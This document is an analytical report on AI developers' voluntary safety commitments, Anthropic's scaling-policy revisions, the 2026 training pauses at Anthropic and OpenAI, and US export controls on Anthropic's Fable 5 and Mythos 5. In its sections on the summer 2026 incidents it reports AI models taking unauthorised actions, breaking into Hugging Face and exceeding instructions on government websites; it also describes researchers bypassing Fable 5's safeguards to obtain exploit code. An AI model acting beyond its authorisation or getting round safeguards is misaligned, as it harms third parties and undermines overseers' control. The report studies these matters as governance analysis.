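Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), would be ready. The third level, ASL-3, deals largely with people with limited resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has since considerably changed what it says it would do if a model reached a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

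| Version | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with stopgap measures that its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "pause training" of any model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place |
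| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay under conditions that depend on rivals, for example "as needed" while it believes it has a significant lead |

Anthropic's 2024 wording had already weakened its general promise of 2023, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

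Anthropic was open about dropping the pledge in 2026 and explained the decision at length, but it was less clear about the other changes in that revision. Its account ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention, for example, that Anthropic had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most of its revisions, but did not for this one, the largest.

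Before that, the policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic (2026) says that needing to comply pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests, at a reasonable cost. If that is right, the promise changed what Anthropic did, at least while keeping it was affordable.

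Anthropic expected the next levels to be far more expensive. Its announcement cited a RAND report which found that the highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Meanwhile, the US government had become less interested in regulation. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

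Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund find this persuasive in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a promise it will not follow, and they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

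Critics mostly object that Anthropic had presented the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". In the LessWrong comments on the post, one critic answered that Anthropic employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times, and had invited people to hold the company to it.

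Both sides are right about the facts. The promise was in the opening paragraph, and the exception was in a footnote. Because a voluntary commitment rests mostly on reputation, what people reasonably believed matters more than the footnote. By that standard Anthropic broke its commitment, though it did so openly and before it had to meet the most demanding requirements. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely see it as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

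METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because no single step triggers a response. Anthropic's new policy relies on regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic has kept these promises so far. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026, and in October it met a goal for automated attacks on its own safeguards almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic both sets these goals and judges whether it has met them, and none of them requires it to stop anything.

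The first real test came in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on its current ones. An early declaration is what one would expect from the honesty argument once the penalty for declaring is gone. It also worries the critics, because under version 3.0 the main unilateral obligation at this threshold was to pursue goals on the roadmap. Anthropic had given up its obligation to pause but kept the option, and later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

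### Clauses that depend on rivals

Williams and Freund recount that the first version of Anthropic's footnote allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would also press the US government for regulation. Under version 3.0, strict safeguards apply only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas previously they applied unless rivals fell short.

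OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar exceptions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system in its "High" or "Critical" risk categories without comparable protection, a clause it disclosed in its changelog. Google DeepMind's 2025 version is looser because it requires no specific act by a rival. It allows the company to consider marginal risk when deciding on a release, meaning how much danger its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The argument for release therefore gets stronger as competitors' models become more dangerous.

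These clauses make sense for each company alone. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that can help with a cyberattack, a second developer loses business by holding back and prevents little harm. But if three developers all have such a clause and the least careful one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the second may relax its own safeguards, and the third can cite both to justify doing the same. The least careful company then sets the standard for all three, a kind of collective weakening that Stelling and colleagues warn about.

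Another clause could raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Because of the limit on cost, this will mostly spread the cheaper improvements.

### Do expensive promises fail more often?

The burden of complying only partly explains which promises developers keep. They also fail to keep easy ones, probably because few people notice. Eight companies did not publish a framework, and half the White House signatories could not show that they invited outsiders to report flaws.

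Four of the leading developers have weakened their strong promises by changing the text. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, along with one to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. Meta replaced its flat ban on releasing high-risk models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added exceptions that depend on what rivals do. None of these studies documents a developer openly breaking a promise to pause that was still in force.

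Companies have good reason to prefer rewriting. Leaving legal penalties aside, the earlier condition for keeping a promise reduces to C < R. But a voluntary commitment can also be withdrawn, at a reputational cost of W. The developer then keeps its promise only when

C < min(R, W)

Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and breaking its promise to pause would cost it $6 billion in lost trust and future business. The company would pause, but if it could withdraw the promise a few months earlier at a cost of $1 billion, it would do that instead, and nobody would record a breach.

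These studies cannot show how much more often strong promises fail, because none of them sorted promises by how much keeping them would go against a company's interests. The examples above were also selected, and the same revisions weakened many trivial promises, such as the timing of Microsoft's reviews. One hint comes from Zhu's categories. Companies' accounts failed to identify 53% of changes to what a company must do after a bad test result, the category that includes pausing, compared with 78% of changes to governance rules. Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between categories, but the gap would make sense if companies expect people to notice when a promise to pause is removed.

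New laws do more to deter developers from breaking a promise than from withdrawing it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A developer that changes its framework instead must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

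## When have developers accepted large costs without being ordered to?

Several times in 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model or stopped part of its training without a legal order. The table lists the main cases. Throughout, both companies kept selling their existing products.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, until it sold a similar model with more safeguards |
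| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

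### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic said only selected organisations would get Mythos Preview (gentic.news, *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders*, 2026). The model was much better at hacking than its predecessors, and Anthropic wanted those organisations to use it to secure their own software first. On 9 June the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, on general sale. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He was probably counting from when the model was ready inside the company.

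Anthropic gave up sales in those months, though outsiders cannot tell how much they were worth. Its own development probably suffered much less, because its staff can use models that customers cannot buy. By August they were heavily using Mythos 5 and a stronger "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that withholds its best model may therefore extend its lead even though it loses revenue.

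The best explanation for the delay is that the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic gave this reason itself and later released a version with more safeguards. Publicity may also have contributed to the decision, since a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its maker. But the danger was at least partly real. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

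Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. According to a timeline in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), it withheld the model, released it and filed for a public offering, all by mid-June. But a company about to sell shares wants revenue, so the offering explains the release better than the delay. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. Victims of a break-in might sue the company whose model made it possible, and a company worried about lawsuits would also wait for better safeguards.

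### The incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was disclosed in July. That month Anthropic also reported three incidents in which its own models took unauthorised actions during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as the tests required, and in one case a misconfigured environment gave them internet access they should not have had. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

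More cases emerged in September, when OpenAI said its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to expose confidential information, but OpenAI considered them serious enough to warn the agencies.

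### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, when it described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

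OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did report that its new monitoring, a continuing expense, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Under a new rule that could cause many smaller stops, staff are expected to pause an activity if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

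The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI paused because its safeguards were not ready. Its models had just broken into another company, and carrying on unchanged would have risked a repeat. OpenAI says it reviewed each type of work before restarting it and prioritised safety research. A pause meant only for show would not have needed such a review, although the account of the review is OpenAI's own.

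OpenAI had other motives for the same decision. A company whose models have hacked someone else has good reason to fear lawsuits, and continuing as before would look terrible in court. OpenAI also needed the government's goodwill for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Developers faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Early in August, officials had briefed some companies on a framework that left it unclear how long a review would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

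Anthropic's conduct that summer is better evidence against publicity as a motive. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. It described these measures only on 1 September, after most of the training had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company that wanted publicity would probably have announced the pause when it began.

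OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November. OpenAI said the pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. Condon reported that it began just hours after OpenAI's 25 September disclosure of incidents involving government websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, the pause began five days before the public learned of those incidents, so bad press about them cannot have triggered it.

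Expected regulation is a weak explanation for the second pause. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but President Trump said that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A shortage of computing power may have made the pause cheaper, because computers that are not training models can often serve customers instead. Demand for Astra had already led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But a shortage would not explain why OpenAI also stopped evaluating its most capable models.

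*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had set it back against competitors. That is plausible, but continuing was also very risky, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. Both of OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will stop to repair a visible failure, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because outsiders feared a failure that had not yet happened.

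### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's November delay is a better test because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. The delay will continue if he is not satisfied by January.

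Some reports confused this with a delay to the model's release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Limits on internal use probably slow research more than a delayed release does, because they deprive the company's researchers of their best tool.

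Six weeks is a long delay for a frontier developer. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could use up half of a three-month lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, the progress lost in six weeks would have taken about twelve weeks to make a year before.

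The true loss is smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). OpenAI had also just lost several weeks to its own safety problems, so the delay set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI than it would have in the spring.

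A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public cannot check this, but a complete sham is unlikely because many people would be in a position to expose it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety and security work, and it has given outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access.

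The share offering is a puzzling explanation for the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. A company that wanted to impress investors with its caution would presumably have announced the delay before selling them shares. Anthropic may have feared that the news would put investors off, or it may have decided late.

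Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement. The offering price of $83 a share had valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $260 billion. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise makes it hard to argue that shareholders saw the delay as a great sacrifice.

Expected regulation is a better explanation for Anthropic's measures than for OpenAI's pauses. The Democrats had just won the House of Representatives, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for the new majority. Amodei was open about wanting to influence legislation, presenting the measures as first steps towards following the law he was proposing. Accepting some limits itself also makes a company more credible when it asks for limits on everyone.

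Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, since a model that did not yet exist could not have harmed anyone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing any weakening of companies' liability for failing to take reasonable care. One would not expect that position from a company mainly worried about being sued, although supporting liability in an essay requires little sacrifice.

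I think a real concern about safeguards and a wish to shape the coming law best explain the November delay. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because either would have led to the same decision.

Anthropic's other new measure was much smaller. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's delay is about a sixth to a quarter as long. He calls it an experiment, and the company can end it at any time.

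### Pressure from staff

Employees have also pushed for restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

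The timing suggests, but does not prove, that staff pressure contributed to OpenAI's second pause. By 11 September, employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. At a company meeting, according to Siddiqui, Altman was already discussing a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals. OpenAI stopped training nine days later, but it had also just had another security failure. Its first pause came before the September resignations but after many employees had signed the July statement on pacing.

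Staff have leverage because developers compete fiercely for them. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable. It increases the reputational damage from refusing a demand (R).

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to go further and leave. Many departures at once would be expensive for a developer and would attract public attention. But people who have left can no longer object in meetings or notice a broken promise, and those who stay may be less cautious. The threat of leaving is probably more useful than leaving, if managers believe it. That threat may weaken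 as AI models do more of the research.

### What boards and trusts can stop

A board can dismiss a chief executive and refuse to approve a plan. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release under OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California.

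Using such powers against the rest of the company is difficult. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

Anthropic's trust has less direct control. The directors it elects still have duties to stockholders, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Directors also learn about dangerous models largely from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Outside evaluators could give directors another source of information if they report to the board as well as to management.

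No report on the 2026 pauses attributes the decision to a board or a trust. Directors may have pressed for restraint in private, but no board or trust is publicly known to have forced a frontier developer to pause training against its executives' wishes. A board can stop only its own company, so it has to worry about rivals as much as the chief executive does.

### How long one company can wait

Amodei has made clear that this worry limits what Anthropic will do. Johnson reads his November essay as saying that Anthropic will not hold back alone while competitors overtake it. The company had made a similar point in June. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports it as saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one developer stopped. Anthropic released Fable 5 four days after that report.

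If a developer will pause only while it stays ahead, its lead sets the maximum length of the pause. A company with a three-month lead could take at most two six-week pauses before it had to pull ahead again, and a company level with its rivals could not pause at all. Under this policy, neither could unilaterally pause for a year, even if safety research needed that long.

Pauses to repair a failure are an exception. OpenAI stopped twice in a close race because it could not safely continue, but it restarted when it believed it had fixed the immediate problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

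Amodei hopes that one company's restraint will lead others to match it. The company that went first would then lose little ground and could wait longer. There is little evidence of this so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their training in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with. Around the time of Anthropic's November announcement, OpenAI proposed shared safety checks that developers would have to pass before building more capable models, but it did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass.

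Amodei does allow for one long unilateral stop, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, and Anthropic's leaders would have reasons to resist that conclusion because of their rivals, their investors and much of their own life's work.

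## How did the US government get models withdrawn and delayed in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided when their own pauses began and ended. In June 2026, the US government twice took such a decision away from a developer. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, which led the company to withdraw them for everyone. Two weeks later, without issuing an order, it got OpenAI to delay the general release of another model.

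### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters sent most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations that would use it to defend software. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

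Within three days the government had a report that someone could get past some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the report to Amazon researchers, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* attributes it to Amazon and five other companies. Amazon's part seems settled, but the other five companies' role is unclear, and they may only have repeated Amazon's test. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

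Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly", Sacks said in a post that Tom's Hardware reported. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's executives were hard to reach.

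In both accounts, the government asked for a withdrawal before ordering one. Anthropic kept the model on sale after the request and removed it after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. This is unusually good evidence about leverage, because the request and the order reached the same company on the same day about the same model, and differed only in legal force. The evidence is weaker if officials did give Anthropic 90 minutes and no details, since the company may not have decided in that time.

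The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its foreign employees also lost access, as did the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

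### How serious was the flaw?

Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". If they were right, Anthropic was in effect selling its most dangerous model to the public.

Anthropic describes a much less serious incident. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

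Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

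The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of the flaw. The company has an interest in playing the flaw down, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government published no evidence during the dispute.

Officials may have had evidence they could not publish. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

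The administration also objected to how Anthropic behaved. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned the company that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary government testing of new models. The officials thought Anthropic then brushed off their concerns. A government that has just heard of a possible flaw in a very widely used model could reasonably want it off the market while it investigates, but that would justify a few days' suspension more easily than the 18 days the controls lasted.

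### The price of getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an approved list, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, whereas about 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier in the month. For a few days, the Commerce Department decided which outside organisations could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off the market.

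The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for current and future models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

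Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. The right-hand column applies the ranking of demands from earlier.

| What Anthropic promised | How much of a burden it is |
|---|---|
| Early access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Middle: it takes time and reveals secrets, but the promise includes no veto |
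| Prompt notice of serious bypasses and misuse, and its threat reports before publication | Weak to middle: mostly a loss of secrecy |
| Staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research | Unclear, because Anthropic gave no amount |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry | Weak: rivals would follow it too |

Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic says the list mixes existing work with new proposals, and it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The order's clearest lasting effect on the product is a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Customers bear part of the burden because the filter also interrupts more harmless coding work.

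Anthropic has not said what the withdrawal cost it. At the revenue Mowshowitz gives for its third quarter, 18 days with nothing on sale would have cost about $3.3 billion. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the loss was probably far smaller. The company may have worried less about lost sales than about the risk of the government switching off its models at will. It had filed confidentially to sell shares, and Bove points out that this risk could have hindered the sale.

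The government kept some influence after it lifted the controls. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on which other organisations, in the United States and abroad, would get Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but it had good reason to avoid a second letter.

### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the slower public process through which the department often writes general export rules.

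The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A single department could therefore act against Anthropic within days of the model's release.

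The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds Lutnick cited, sections 4817 and 744.22. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the ban on foreign users inside the United States depends on a third provision, the deemed-export rule.

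| Provision | What it covers | Why it fits awkwardly |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act | Interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security | Another part of the section requires consultation between agencies and public notice |
| Section 744.22(b) of the regulations | Licences for items at risk of reaching military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia | The order covered every country and almost every foreigner |
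| Section 734.13(b) of the regulations, the deemed-export rule | Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as exporting it to their home country | Users get answers from the model without seeing the technology behind it |

Lawyers disagree about how weak this makes the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) three days after the order, before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. He found the likely legal framework at least plausible on its face, and much better than the one behind the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls using those grounds for a worldwide ban "without precedent".

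### Is using a model remotely an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer, while the weights stay with the company. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June.

Congress also seems to have assumed that the department lacked this power. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

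The deemed-export rule has a similar problem, because it applies only when someone "releases" technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

The government could respond by pointing to distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, access may amount to release. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument by comparing it to the treatment of object code. Reconstructing source code from object code is also possible but slow, and the regulations do not treat handing over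 object code as a deemed export.

The government has a better argument if it treats the model's answers as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology broadly enough that instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This avoids the problem with "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers to harmless questions. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a factual question on which the two sides disagree.

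The law applies most clearly to the model weights, because a foreign employee who handles them probably receives controlled technology. But controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and it might have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, took these doubts to court. It employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued the government in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that one of Legion's arguments was that no existing export classification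 covers access to models in the cloud.

The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. There has been no public sign of a ruling since, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* has not settled whether remote use is an export. A judge might decide that lifting the controls left nothing to rule on, though Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing over the supply-chain designation. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes from the episode that companies may get better and faster results by negotiating than by suing. A legally doubtful order can therefore still work well. The government did not need to win in court, because Anthropic could expect to get its models back sooner by negotiating than by suing.

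### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

The White House only asked OpenAI to begin with a limited release of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had no order to challenge. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

OpenAI's announcement left it unclear whether the company would have staged the release anyway. Politico reported that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. If that is right, the government caused the whole delay. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attacks against its safeguards, which suggests it was nearly ready to launch.

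OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The Commerce Department approved the release after CAISI ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. So OpenAI let the government decide when it could sell a product, although no law required it to.

The letter to Anthropic probably explains much of this. When OpenAI announced the limited preview, Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks and had no return date. Before 12 June, a developer could reasonably have thought that the government would not or could not block a model. Afterwards, the probability of a sanction (p in the condition for compliance) was well above zero.

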